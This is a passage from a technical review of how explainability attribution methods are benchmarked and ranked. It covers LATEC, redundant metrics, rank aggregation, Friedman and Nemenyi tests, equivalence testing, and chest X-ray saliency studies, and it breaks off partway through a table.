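Klein and colleagues recommend trying Expected Gradients first because it "consistently" ranks among the best methods for faithfulness and robustness. The image results support this, as it has the best mean rank for robustness and comes first for faithfulness on both the convolutional networks and the Transformers. But its ranks on individual faithfulness metrics range from first on insertion to 11th on two others. On point clouds, its mean ranks are 8.0 for faithfulness and 7.5 for robustness, compared with the 7.5 expected from ranking the 14 methods at random.

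Gevaert and colleagues tested Expected Gradients in 2022, although the LATEC paper calls it curious that none of the related studies it reviewed had done so.

LIME and KernelSHAP had some of the worst faithfulness ranks on images, and Klein and colleagues advise against using them for complex, high-dimensional data. But they ran both methods with only ten random samples per image. They divided each image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so a 224 × 224 image has 196 patches, and ten samples are far too few to estimate the effect of each patch. *DocXEval* used 200 samples for the same two methods. Their poor results in LATEC may therefore be due more to the small number of samples than to the methods themselves.

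On images, Expected Gradients ranks last of the 17 methods on all three complexity metrics, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) ranks first on all three. The mean rank is 12 for Grad-CAM and 14 for Grad-CAM++. Klein and colleagues found these low rankings counter-intuitive, because Grad-CAM's maps look more compact and less noisy than most.

None of the three complexity metrics uses the positions of the pixels. Sparseness measures how unequal the scores are, a second metric measures their entropy (how evenly they are spread), and the third counts the scores above a threshold. Shuffling a map's pixels would leave all three unchanged. A map with 500 bright specks scattered over the image therefore counts as simpler than one with a single blob of 5,000 equally bright pixels, although a person would probably find the blob easier to read. The metrics disagree little because they all ignore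 position, so their agreement isn't evidence that they measure how understandable a map is. Klein and colleagues recommend developing new metrics or asking people directly.

*DocXEval* reduces a related problem by adding up every method's scores over the same words and image patches before calculating any metric. This stops a method from gaining or losing just because its maps are coarser. This approach still does not account for whether the important patches are next to each other.

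### Similar metrics as a hidden weight

LATEC uses many metrics so that no single one decides the result. This works only if the metrics add different information. If two metrics always rank the methods the same way, including both has the same effect on the average rank as counting one of them twice.

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) looked for such duplicates among 14 metrics. They scored nine attribution methods and three reference maps (random scores, an edge detector and a fixed blob in the centre) on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each pair of metrics, they calculated Kendall's tau, the share of method pairs that both metrics rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. They considered two metrics potentially redundant if tau was above 0.9, which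 means that the metrics rank more than 95% of method pairs in the same order.

| Pair of metrics | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness and entropy | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Max-Sensitivity and its average version | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

No pair of faithfulness metrics reached a tau of 0.9. Tau compares the order of the methods, so it is a better test of redundancy than the correlations across images that Gevaert and colleagues used in their pilot. But it depends on which methods are compared and on the metrics' settings, and twelve maps are a small sample. For pixel flipping, the correlation between rankings produced with two different masking rules could be below 0.2.

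By this standard, LATEC contains duplicate metrics. Its three relative stability metrics make up half of the robustness score. On images, no method's rank differs by more than one place between them, and tau is 0.97 for each pair. Expected Gradients comes first on all three. On the other three robustness metrics, its mean rank would be 7.3, and six methods would do better. If the relative stability metrics are counted as one, Expected Gradients stays first with a mean rank of 5.75, but simple gradients drop from second place to a tie for fourth. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that passes back only positive signals, rises from seventh to second.

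The case is even clearer for the volumes, where three of the eleven faithfulness metrics (faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimate and a monotonicity metric) rank all 17 methods identically. Most of that ranking follows the order in which the paper lists the methods, which suggests that many scores were tied and the software broke the ties by position. If these three metrics count as one, a method that combines attention weights with LRP falls from second place to fifth.

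Karagoz and colleagues measured both the share of a map's scores inside the annotated region and the share outside it. The two always add up to 1, so they left the second out of their rankings as a duplicate. When metrics are similar but not exact duplicates, one can average the ranks within each group of similar metrics before averaging across groups, though someone still has to decide which metrics belong together.

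### Significance tests that treat metrics as a sample

Klein and colleagues tested whether two methods differ by comparing their ranks with the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test. For robustness on images, for example, they compared one method's six ranks with another's. The unit of analysis is therefore the metric, and the p-value would indicate whether the difference is likely to hold for other metrics drawn from the same population.

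But Klein and colleagues chose well-known metrics from common software libraries rather than drawing them at random from a population. The metrics also aren't independent, as the relative stability metrics show. The test treats the two sets of ranks as unrelated samples, even though the same metrics produced both, so a paired test would fit better.

The samples are also small. With three complexity metrics, there are only 20 ways to divide six ranks into two groups of three, so the exact two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/20 = 0.10. Even the difference between Expected Gradients and LRP, which are at opposite ends of the complexity ranking for images on every metric, can't be significant at the 0.05 level. With six robustness metrics, the lowest possible p-value is 0.002, but seventeen methods make 136 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0004. Klein and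 colleagues acknowledge that the test has limited power and advise readers to consider the other results too.

*DocXEval* tests each metric separately. It compares the methods across combinations of dataset and model, first with a Friedman test for any difference among the methods and then with Holm-corrected Wilcoxon signed-rank tests for each pair. These tests address a clearer question, whether a difference on one metric holds across datasets and models. The combinations aren't fully independent, because the same eight datasets appear with several models.

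For claims about new images, one could resample the images and recalculate the whole ranking each time. One can check how much the choice of metrics matters, without needing a p-value, by leaving out one metric or group of metrics at a time and reporting whether the order changes.

### When new methods change the winner

The way metrics are combined can decide which method wins, even if everyone agrees on the scores. Here are invented scores for five methods on three metrics, where higher is better:

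| Method | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Mean rescaled score | Average rank, A to C only | Average rank, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.46 | – | 3.00 |
| E | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.42 | – | 3.33 |

The rescaled scores use min-max scaling, which sets the lowest score on each metric to 0 and the highest to 1. Suppose first that a paper tests only A, B and C. B has a better mean rescaled score than A because it is far ahead on metric 3 and barely behind on the others. A has the better average rank because it wins on two of the three metrics, and ranks don't reflect its margin of only 0.02.

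Now the paper adds D and E. Both score between A and B on metric 3, so A drops from second to fourth on that metric. A and B keep the first two places on metrics 1 and 2. B now has the better average rank, although the scores of A and B have not changed.

Min-max scaling has a similar weakness. D and E don't affect it, because they don't set a new highest or lowest score. But suppose metric 3 has no upper limit and a sixth method scores 9.0 on it, while matching C on the other two metrics. The difference between A and B on metric 3 then nearly disappears after rescaling, and A takes the lead by 0.670 to 0.663. Min-max scaling also exaggerates small differences. If all methods score between 0.50 and 0.52 on a metric, a lead of 0.02 counts as much as the largest lead on any other metric.

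Real benchmarks have this problem too. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, studied a benchmark that scores language models on accuracy, speed and other metrics in 57 exam subjects. In 44 of those subjects, adding one model could reverse the order of two others by average rank. For example, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until Llama 2 was added. Llama 2 was less accurate than either but faster than Claude 3 Opus, so adding it lowered Claude's speed rank by one.

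A researcher can also cause such a change deliberately. In *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) describe a researcher who adds weaker versions of a new method to its comparison with an existing one. Suppose the new and existing methods each win on five of ten datasets, so both have an average rank of 1.5. The researcher then adds three weaker versions that always rank just below the new method. The existing method falls to fifth place on the datasets where the new one wins, while the new method stays second on the others. The new method's average rank is still 1.5, but the existing one's is now 3.0. Benavoli and colleagues recommend testing pairs with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test or the sign test, which use only the scores of the two methods being compared.

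Adding methods isn't always harmful. *Two Criteria for Performance Analysis of Optimization Algorithms* (2024) points out that new entries are more likely to fall into a large gap between two scores than into a small one, so with enough entries, differences in rank start to reflect differences in score. In the example, D and E both fell into the large gap on metric 3, and the ranking with five methods now agrees with the rescaled scores. This works only if the added methods are reasonably varied, so adding weaker versions of one method would not have the same effect.

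### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Economists know this problem from voting, with metrics as voters and methods as candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that with at least two voters and three candidates, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible set of rankings.
- It produces a consistent overall ranking.
- If every metric ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
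- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each metric orders A and B.
- No single metric always determines the result.

Average rank breaks the fourth condition, as D and E showed. Majority voting, where A beats B if it wins on more metrics, meets that condition but can produce cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 exam subjects when they searched sets of three metrics.

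The theorem's conclusion can be avoided, for example when the metrics happen to produce compatible rankings. Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting is consistent if the methods can be arranged in a line so that each metric ranks one method highest and the others lower the further they are from it. This condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tested.

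Another way is to use the sizes of the scores, which Arrow's theorem leaves out. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) does this for classifiers and requires scores from different datasets to be on comparable scales. This condition is hard to meet for attribution metrics, because there is no natural way to convert between a drop in class probability and a Gini coefficient. One can also accept a partial ranking that leaves some methods unranked against each other, as *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) proposes for optimisation algorithms.

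### Weights, Pareto fronts and separate scores

A weighted score makes the importance of each metric explicit. In the example, if metrics 1 and 2 have equal weights, B has the better rescaled score whenever metric 3 gets more than about 5.5% of the total weight. Reporting this threshold is more useful than reporting one set of weights, because readers with different priorities can see whether they would choose B.

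The Pareto front needs no weights. One method beats another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one, and the front contains every method that no other method beats. In the example, B beats C, D and E on every metric, so the front contains only A and B. Adding or removing other methods can't change whether A beats B. But a tiny advantage can be enough to put a method on the front. A is there only because of its two leads of 0.02, so its place is uncertain if the confidence intervals of those differences include zero.

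The front also tends to be large. Seven of the 17 methods are on it for LATEC's volumes, using the mean ranks for faithfulness, robustness and complexity. One of them is LRP, which has the best mean rank for complexity but the worst for faithfulness.

The main argument for a single composite score is that users often have to choose one method. For example, a hospital's software may show doctors only one attribution map for each scan. Without a formula for combining metrics, the developers would still weigh faithfulness against robustness, but nobody else could check how they did it. A composite can also be more precise than the individual metrics if several of them measure the same property with independent errors.

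The argument against combining the metrics into a single number is that the weights, even equal ones, are a judgement about what matters, and a single number makes this easy to miss. Weighting LATEC's 20 metrics equally would give faithfulness 55% of the total weight, robustness 30% and complexity 15%, because researchers have invented more faithfulness metrics. On volumes, this weighting puts Expected Gradients ahead of DeepLIFT, with average ranks of 6.5 and 7.0. Weighting the three properties equally makes the two methods practically equal, at 6.44 and 6.45. LATEC itself doesn't combine the three properties.

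The right weights depend on the task. According to *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024), faithfulness matters more than low complexity for auditing a model, while robustness matters more than faithfulness for working out how a different input would have changed the output. A general-purpose method may be used for either task, so a paper introducing one should report the separate scores without naming an overall winner. A developer with a particular task in mind can reasonably use a weighted score. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), which proposes a standard form for documenting metrics, asks authors whose metrics conflict to state which property takes priority for the intended use and why.

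## Whether rankings carry over to other models

A developer who picks an attribution method from a published ranking often applies it to a network the ranking didn't cover. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, reviewed the experiments in 15 earlier papers and found that the datasets and networks varied widely. Only three of the 15 had examined whether evaluations were consistent.

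### Eight methods in 26 test cases

Duan and colleagues scored eight attribution methods with deletion, in both orders. They used six convolutional networks and four datasets: ImageNet, Food-101 (dishes), Places-365 (scenes) and NWPU-RESISC45 (landscapes and buildings seen from above). They tested 13 of the 24 possible network-dataset pairs. With two deletion orders, this makes 26 test cases, each with its own ranking of the methods.

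They compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Here $d$ is the difference between a method's ranks in two test cases and $n$ is the number of methods. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. Duan and colleagues called a correlation strong if it was above 0.8 and weak if it was below 0.6. For three of the networks and three of the datasets, they changed one factor at a time:

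| What changed | Pairs of rankings | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 18 | 2 |
| Dataset | 18 | 5 |
| Deletion order | 9 | 0 |

When the most relevant pixels were removed first on ImageNet, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) was the worst method for Inception-v4 but did much better for ResNet-18 and VGG-19.

The limit of 0.8 is strict for eight methods. If the method in first place drops to fifth and the other seven keep their order, the correlation falls to 0.76. Many of the pairs without a strong correlation may therefore still share most of the ranking. Methods with nearly equal scores can also swap places by chance.

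The rankings were much more stable within a single training run. For a ResNet-18 trained on the images described above, the ranking after 200 epochs (passes through the training data) was almost the same as after 100 or 150, and only slightly different from the one after 50. A network usually changes little late in training, so this is fairly weak evidence that rankings carry over to other models. A more informative test would train the same architecture several times from different random starting weights. If the rankings differed between those copies, some of the difference in rankings between architectures would come from chance in training.

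Duan and colleagues also tried ROAD, Rong and colleagues' version of deletion, on four test cases (ResNet-18 on the images from above and Inception-v4 on food, each in both deletion orders). They again found no strong correlation. Rong and colleagues only wanted the two deletion orders to agree, and the correlation of 0.58 they reported would count as weak here, so the new result doesn't contradict theirs. Four of the six pairs differ in both network and dataset, so we can't tell from them whether the network or the dataset caused the disagreement.

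### One score from 26 rankings

To combine the rankings, Duan and colleagues gave each method a score called its Meta-Rank. For each pair of methods $p$ and $q$, they took the share $P$ of test cases in which $p$ beat $q$, and looked for scores $\kappa$ that satisfy

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log \frac{P}{1 - P}$$

If $p$ wins 20 of the 26 cases, for example, its score should be log(20/6) = 1.2 higher than the other method's. Eight methods give 28 such equations, one for each pair, and usually no set of eight scores satisfies them all exactly, so the resulting scores are a compromise between them.

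Gradient × input came first with 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients with 2.07 and DeepLIFT with 1.08. Deconvolution, an early relative of guided backpropagation, came last with −3.97. The eight scores add up to zero, so a negative score means that a method is below the average of these eight, not that it is worse than random.

Gradient × input has a small lead. A difference of 0.25 corresponds to winning about 56% of the test cases, or 15 out of 26, and a sign test on 15 wins gives p = 0.56. Deconvolution scores 4.5 below the other methods on average, which corresponds to odds of more than 90 to 1 if the logarithms are natural. But 26 cases can't give odds higher than 25 to 1 unless one method wins every time, and then the formula gives infinity. The software must have replaced infinity with a finite number, and deconvolution's score depends on that number.

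Duan and colleagues hope that a wide range of test cases will even out the bias from masking pixels, but it can't if the same masking rule favours the same method in every case. Picard and colleagues' proof for linear models suggests that this may have happened, because setting pixels to zero favours gradient × input. The mix of cases also matters. Five of the 13 network-dataset pairs use the images from above and three use ImageNet, so the images from above have more influence.

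### From convolutional networks to Transformers

Duan and colleagues left out Vision Transformers because most attribution methods were designed for convolutional networks. Nishankar and colleagues included seven of them in their 2026 benchmark, along with the convolutional ResNet-50. In ViT-B/16, the plain version, every image patch can draw on every other patch. Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT limit these connections in different ways to reduce computation, and MobileViT combines them with convolutions. The two EfficientViTs use linear attention, which requires less computation. Nishankar and colleagues tested all eight networks on the same photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object outlines.

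The table shows pointing game scores for seven of the eleven methods that work on every network. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies over noisy copies of an image, while SmoothGrad averages it. The average ranks in the last column follow from the published scores for all eight networks:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
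| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 2.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 4.1 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 4.3 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 4.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 5.4 |
| Gradients | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 9.0 |
| Gradient × input | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 9.5 |

A ranking of attribution methods on one network is far from a reliable guide to their ranking on another. Grad-CAM, for example, shares first place on ResNet-50 and comes last on EfficientViT-B2. Over all 28 pairs of networks, the average rank correlation is 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48). Randomly shuffled rankings gave 0.00 ± 0.06, so the networks do agree more than chance would produce. If the interval comes from resampling the 28 pairs, it is too narrow, because each network appears in seven of them.

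Much of the disagreement comes from Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, two closely related methods that perform poorly on particular networks. The correlation between the rankings of all eleven methods on ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 is only 0.17. Without Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, it is 0.87, and the average over all pairs of networks rises from 0.35 to about 0.60. The other nine methods thus keep much of their order, but leaving out methods after seeing the results isn't a fair test of whether rankings transfer.

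Nishankar and colleagues think linear attention causes the failure on EfficientViT. Linear attention mixes information from the whole image into every cell of the last layer, so a cell's position is a weaker guide to where the evidence is. In a check on 20 images, the activity in that layer was indeed more even than in Swin-B. But the networks also differ in size, from about 9 to 88 million parameters, and the study can't fully separate the effect of size from that of architecture.

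Grad-CAM's results also depend on the software and the layer. On ViT-B/16, its average Max-Sensitivity was 1.94 in the main benchmark and 0.27 in a second implementation that Nishankar and colleagues ran on 100 images. Some apparent differences between networks may therefore come from how the software applies Grad-CAM to each one.

### Scores compared with chance

Grad-CAM's fall from 0.98 to 0.55 looks like a loss of a little under half. It is worse than that, because a random point scores about 0.61. One can correct a score for chance by calculating how far it lies between the chance level and a perfect score:

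$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

This turns 0.98 into 0.95 and 0.55 into −0.15, which is worse than guessing.

The high scores need a second look too, because the boxes are large and usually near the centre. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the map's total score falls inside the exact outline of the object. A random map gets 0.18 on this measure, the average share of the image inside the outline. Grad-CAM's results change a lot:

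| Network | Pointing game | Corrected for chance | Share inside the outline | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| MaxViT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| MobileViT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | −0.15 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

On the three networks with a perfect pointing game score, 40% to 49% of the map's total attribution lies outside the object. Part of this is unavoidable because Grad-CAM's grid on Swin-B and MaxViT has only 7 × 7 cells, each 32 pixels wide, which is too coarse to follow the object's outline. VarGrad, which works at full resolution, ties with Grad-CAM on two of the eight networks and beats it on three.

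The stricter measure doesn't make rankings transfer better. For the six methods with published results, the average rank correlation between networks is about 0.37.

A random point is also an easy baseline to beat in the pointing game. Always choosing the centre of the image would probably score higher than 0.61, since the boxes are usually central. A fixed central blob, like the one Stassin and colleagues used, would show how much of a high score comes from the way people frame photographs.

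### When the mean and the median disagree

Comparing methods across networks requires reducing each method's scores on a network to a single number, such as the mean or median. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM++ had a mean Max-Sensitivity of 18.1 but a median of 2.0. Grad-CAM was more stable by either measure (0.27 and 0.24), so the choice between mean and median doesn't change the order of these two methods.

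On EfficientViT-B1, the ranking of Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM depends on whether the median or the mean is used. Grad-CAM++ has the better median, 0.71 against 0.89, but its mean is far worse, 276 against 1.49. Nearly all of that 276 comes from one image with a value of about 23,000. Nishankar and colleagues attribute such extremes to the formula for the weights in Grad-CAM++, which divides by a number that can come close to zero.

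Both averages exclude images for which a method produces no usable map. Grad-CAM++ produced no usable map for 78 of 100 images with MaxViT, so its median of 0.77 describes only the other 22. A user would want to know the failure rate before looking at either average.

### The Friedman test

To test whether the methods differ across networks, Nishankar and colleagues followed *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006), which recommends the Friedman test for comparing several classifiers on several datasets. Here attribution methods replace the classifiers and networks replace the datasets.

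The test ranks the $k$ methods separately on each of the $N$ networks and calculates each method's average rank $R_j$. If the methods were interchangeable, all the average ranks would be close to $(k+1)/2$, which is 6 for eleven methods. The Friedman statistic measures how far they are from this value:

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)} \left( \sum_j R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4} \right)$$

The pointing game gives 34.6 after a small correction for ties. If the methods were interchangeable, the value would be about 10 on average, and the probability of getting 34.6 or higher would be 0.00015.

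The statistic contains the same information as the average rank correlation between networks, $\bar\rho$:

$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{N-1} \left( \frac{\chi^2_F}{k-1} - 1 \right)$$

For the pointing game, this gives (34.6/10 − 1)/7 = 0.35, the figure reported for the transfer of rankings. It is close to Krippendorff's alpha with networks instead of images as the raters. The last column of the next table shows the formula's result for all five metrics. The faithfulness estimate removes pixels in steps and correlates the drops in output with the scores of the removed pixels.

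| Metric | Friedman statistic | p-value | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness | 61.6 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.74 |
| Max-Sensitivity | 36.8 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.38 |
| Pointing game | 34.6 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.35 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 22.9 | 0.011 | 0.18 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 8.6 | 0.57 | −0.02 |

A significant Friedman test therefore shows only that the networks' rankings agree more than unrelated rankings would, not that a ranking from one network will hold on another. Sparseness rankings carry over best, but mainly because some methods always produce coarse maps and others fine ones.

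With a Bonferroni correction for five metrics, the p-value for the faithfulness estimate rises from 0.011 to 0.055, and Nishankar and colleagues call this result inconclusive. But Demšar notes that the usual approximation for the p-value needs more than about 10 datasets and is too conservative, and gives a better one by Iman and Davenport:

$$F_F = \frac{(N-1)\chi^2_F}{N(k-1) - \chi^2_F}$$

For the faithfulness estimate, this is 7 × 22.9/(80 − 22.9) = 2.81, which gives p ≈ 0.006, or 0.03 after the correction, so the result would then be significant.

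### How far apart two methods must be

The Friedman test doesn't show which methods differ. For this, Nishankar and colleagues used the Nemenyi test, which calls two methods different if their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference:

$$CD = q \sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

The square root is the standard error of the difference between two average ranks. If all orderings of the methods are equally likely, the difference between two methods' ranks on one network has a variance of $k(k+1)/6$, which is 22 for eleven methods. Averaging over eight networks divides this variance by 8, so the standard error is $\sqrt{22/8} \approx 1.66$.

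The factor $q$ is larger than the usual 1.96 because eleven methods make 55 pairs. It comes from the distribution of the gap between the best and the worst of several equal methods. Demšar's list of values stops at ten methods. CSULB's *Table of Critical Values for Studentized Range (Q or q)*, from California State University, Long Beach, gives 4.55 for eleven groups, and dividing by √2 gives about 3.22. With the more exact value of 3.219:

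$$CD = 3.219 \sqrt{\frac{11 \times 12}{6 \times 8}} = 5.34$$

Average ranks range from 1 to 11, and two methods must be more than half of that range apart to differ significantly. For the pointing game, the test finds a significant difference between SmoothGrad and only two other methods, simple gradients and gradient × input.

$N$ is the number of networks, not photographs, so lowering the critical difference to two ranks would require 3.219² × 132/(6 × 2²) ≈ 57 networks. Even then, the test would fail to detect a true difference of exactly two ranks about half the time.

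Other fields have the same problem. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) compares seven ways of generating explanations on six datasets, and its critical difference is 3.68 on a rank scale from 1 to 7. *GraphNetz* (2026), a benchmark of neural networks for graph data, finds no significant differences among four architectures on ten tasks. The largest gap is 0.80 ranks, below the critical difference of 1.48. It also reports paired tests within each task, so readers can see differences on single tasks that don't hold across all ten.

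### When other methods decide the comparison

Because the Nemenyi test uses average ranks, its result for two methods can change when a study adds others. In one example from Benavoli and colleagues, methods A and B each win on ten of 20 datasets by the same margin, so any direct test gives p = 1. When three other methods are added, the average ranks of A and B differ by 1.5, slightly more than the 1.4 required for a significant difference.

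The test on average ranks can also miss a clear difference. In a simulation with 20 datasets, method B was usually better than method A, and three other methods were far better than both. A sign test on A and B alone detected the difference between them 94% of the time, while the average-rank test detected it less than 5% of the time. The three other methods raised the critical difference, even though they never ranked between A and B.

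Nishankar and colleagues' results show both effects. In the pointing game, SmoothGrad beats Integrated Gradients on all eight networks, but their average ranks are only 4.7 apart, so the Nemenyi test finds no significant difference between them. SmoothGrad is also more than one rank ahead of Grad-CAM on average, although Grad-CAM wins on five of the eight networks and their mean scores are practically equal (0.874 and 0.875). SmoothGrad's better average rank comes from the EfficientViTs, where Grad-CAM falls behind nearly every other method, so it doesn't show which of the two scores better in general.

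With eight networks, the pairwise tests that Benavoli and colleagues prefer, Wilcoxon and sign, can't give a two-sided p-value below 2/2⁸ = 0.0078. A Bonferroni correction for 55 pairs requires a p-value of 0.0009, so no pair could be significant, even if one method won on every network. Reaching that threshold would take at least 12 networks. With eight, a researcher can test at most six pairs if any result is to be significant, and must choose them before seeing the scores.

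In *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) reject the corrections as well, because correcting makes the result for one pair depend on how many other methods are in the study. They propose a table that gives each pair's mean difference, its numbers of wins, ties and losses, and an uncorrected Wilcoxon p-value. For Grad-CAM against SmoothGrad, it would show a mean difference of 0.001, with five wins and three losses.

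This makes each comparison stable, but if the methods in all 55 pairs were equally good, two or three pairs would still have p < 0.05 by chance. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues therefore use the p-value to describe the benchmark, not to predict results on new data. This makes sense for networks too, because researchers don't choose them at random. Two of the eight networks here are EfficientViTs and only one is purely convolutional, so the average is weak evidence about networks in general.

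### Can faithfulness correlation rank methods?

Nishankar and colleagues conclude that faithfulness correlation can't rank methods, partly from a band that describes scores for single images rather than their average. If the standard error of an average over 1,000 images is about 0.007, the metric clearly separates some methods. On EfficientViT-B1, Grad-CAM++ averages 0.085 and Integrated Gradients −0.047, a gap of more than 12 standard errors even if the two sets of scores are unrelated. On PVT-v2 the order is reversed, with −0.041 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.078 for Integrated Gradients. If these averages are as precise as they seem, faithfulness correlation ranks methods reliably on each network, and the Friedman test would give a high p-value because the order changes between networks, not because the metric is too noisy.

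However, many of the published averages appear to cover far fewer than 1,000 images. For the last five networks in the pointing game table, 53 of the 55 scores end in an even digit, such as 0.62 or 0.88. With 1,000 images, about half should end in an odd digit, but with 50 images, every score would be a multiple of 0.02. The faithfulness correlation averages also fit this explanation. On a typical network, they vary by about 0.03 from method to method, which is close to the standard error of 0.033 expected with 50 images. If so, the apparent reversal between EfficientViT-B1 and PVT-v2 could be chance. Nishankar and colleagues plan to release the per-image scores, which would show how many images each average covers.

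The metric's settings explain most of the spread between images. For each image, Nishankar and colleagues removed only 20 random sets of pixels, and a correlation based on 20 unrelated pairs of numbers has a standard deviation of 1/√19 = 0.229, almost the same as the observed 0.234. Each set contained only 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels, so removing it may hardly have changed the output. The default of 100 sets would reduce the noise to about 0.10, and removing more pixels per set might produce a stronger signal. Nishankar and colleagues rightly limit their conclusion to the settings they tested.

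### Why p = 0.57 doesn't show equality

A high p-value can't show that the methods don't differ on this metric, although Nishankar and colleagues also write that the p-value of 0.57 "supports a genuine null". With eleven methods and eight networks, the average rank correlation must reach about 0.12 for p < 0.05. If the true correlation were 0.1, the test would miss it more than half the time, but a ranking averaged over 57 networks would still have a reliability of 0.86 by the Spearman–Brown formula.

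*Time for a change* gives an example in which comparing the same two classifiers on two datasets gave p-values of 0.62 and 0.60. Nearly all the measured differences in accuracy were below one percentage point on one dataset, but they were much more spread out on the other. Despite the similar p-values, only the dataset with the small differences gave much reason to think that the classifiers were equally good.

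An equivalence test is designed to support such a claim. *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets* (2016) describes it as a way to prove a weaker version of the null hypothesis, namely that the difference is too small to matter. The researcher:

1. chooses the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice, before seeing the results;
2. calculates a 90% confidence interval for the mean difference, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level;
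3. calls the methods equivalent if the whole interval lies within the chosen limits.

With the eight networks as the units of analysis, the mean difference in faithfulness correlation between Grad-CAM and simple gradients is 0.002, and a paired t-test gives p = 0.93. This high p-value doesn't show that the methods are equal. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.033 to 0.036, so they aren't shown to be equivalent within ±0.02. Showing that would take about 24 networks with the same mean and spread. The methods would count as equivalent with a limit of ±0.05, but that limit is generous because all the averages in the study lie between −0.072 and 0.085.

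Bayesian methods use the same idea. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) calculates the probability that a difference lies within a "region of practical equivalence", which it sets at ±1 percentage point of accuracy. When *Time for a change* applied such a region to 341 comparisons that had shown no significant difference, only 74 had a probability of equivalence above 95%. The data for the other 267 were not enough to establish either a difference or equivalence.

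Attribution metrics have no accepted limit like the one percentage point for accuracy. A difference of 0.02 in faithfulness correlation has no obvious meaning for someone looking at a map, so researchers would have to justify the limit, for example by measuring how much the score changes when a map becomes visibly worse. Two methods that are equivalent on average may also differ on a particular network. In the example, the difference between Grad-CAM and simple gradients ranges from −0.093 on PVT-v2 to 0.069 on EfficientViT-B1.

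## Chest X-ray studies with expert annotations

For chest X-rays, researchers can check whether an attribution method's localization score comes close to that of a radiologist, or of a network trained to locate the disease, on the same image. Localization scores on ordinary photographs have no natural standard for what counts as good enough.

### Four criteria instead of a ranking

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on two public datasets. One has outlines of every pneumothorax (a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall), and the other has boxes around signs of pneumonia. The test sets contained 246 X-rays with pneumothorax and 601 with pneumonia. Most of the maps came from InceptionV3, a convolutional network trained only to detect whether an X-ray showed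 the disease.

They set four criteria:

- Localization: the map matches the annotation better than the average of all the annotations in the training and validation data does. The metric is the area under the precision–recall curve.
- Sensitivity to the weights: the map changes enough when random numbers replace the network's weights.
- Repeatability: two separately trained copies of InceptionV3 give similar maps.
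- Reproducibility: InceptionV3 and a different network, DenseNet121, give similar maps.

The last three use the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no similar structure. Maps from two networks had to score above 0.5. After randomization, the similarity to the original map had to fall below the average similarity between maps of two randomly chosen X-rays. The table shows on which datasets each method passed:

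| Method | Localization | Sensitivity to weights | Repeatability | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
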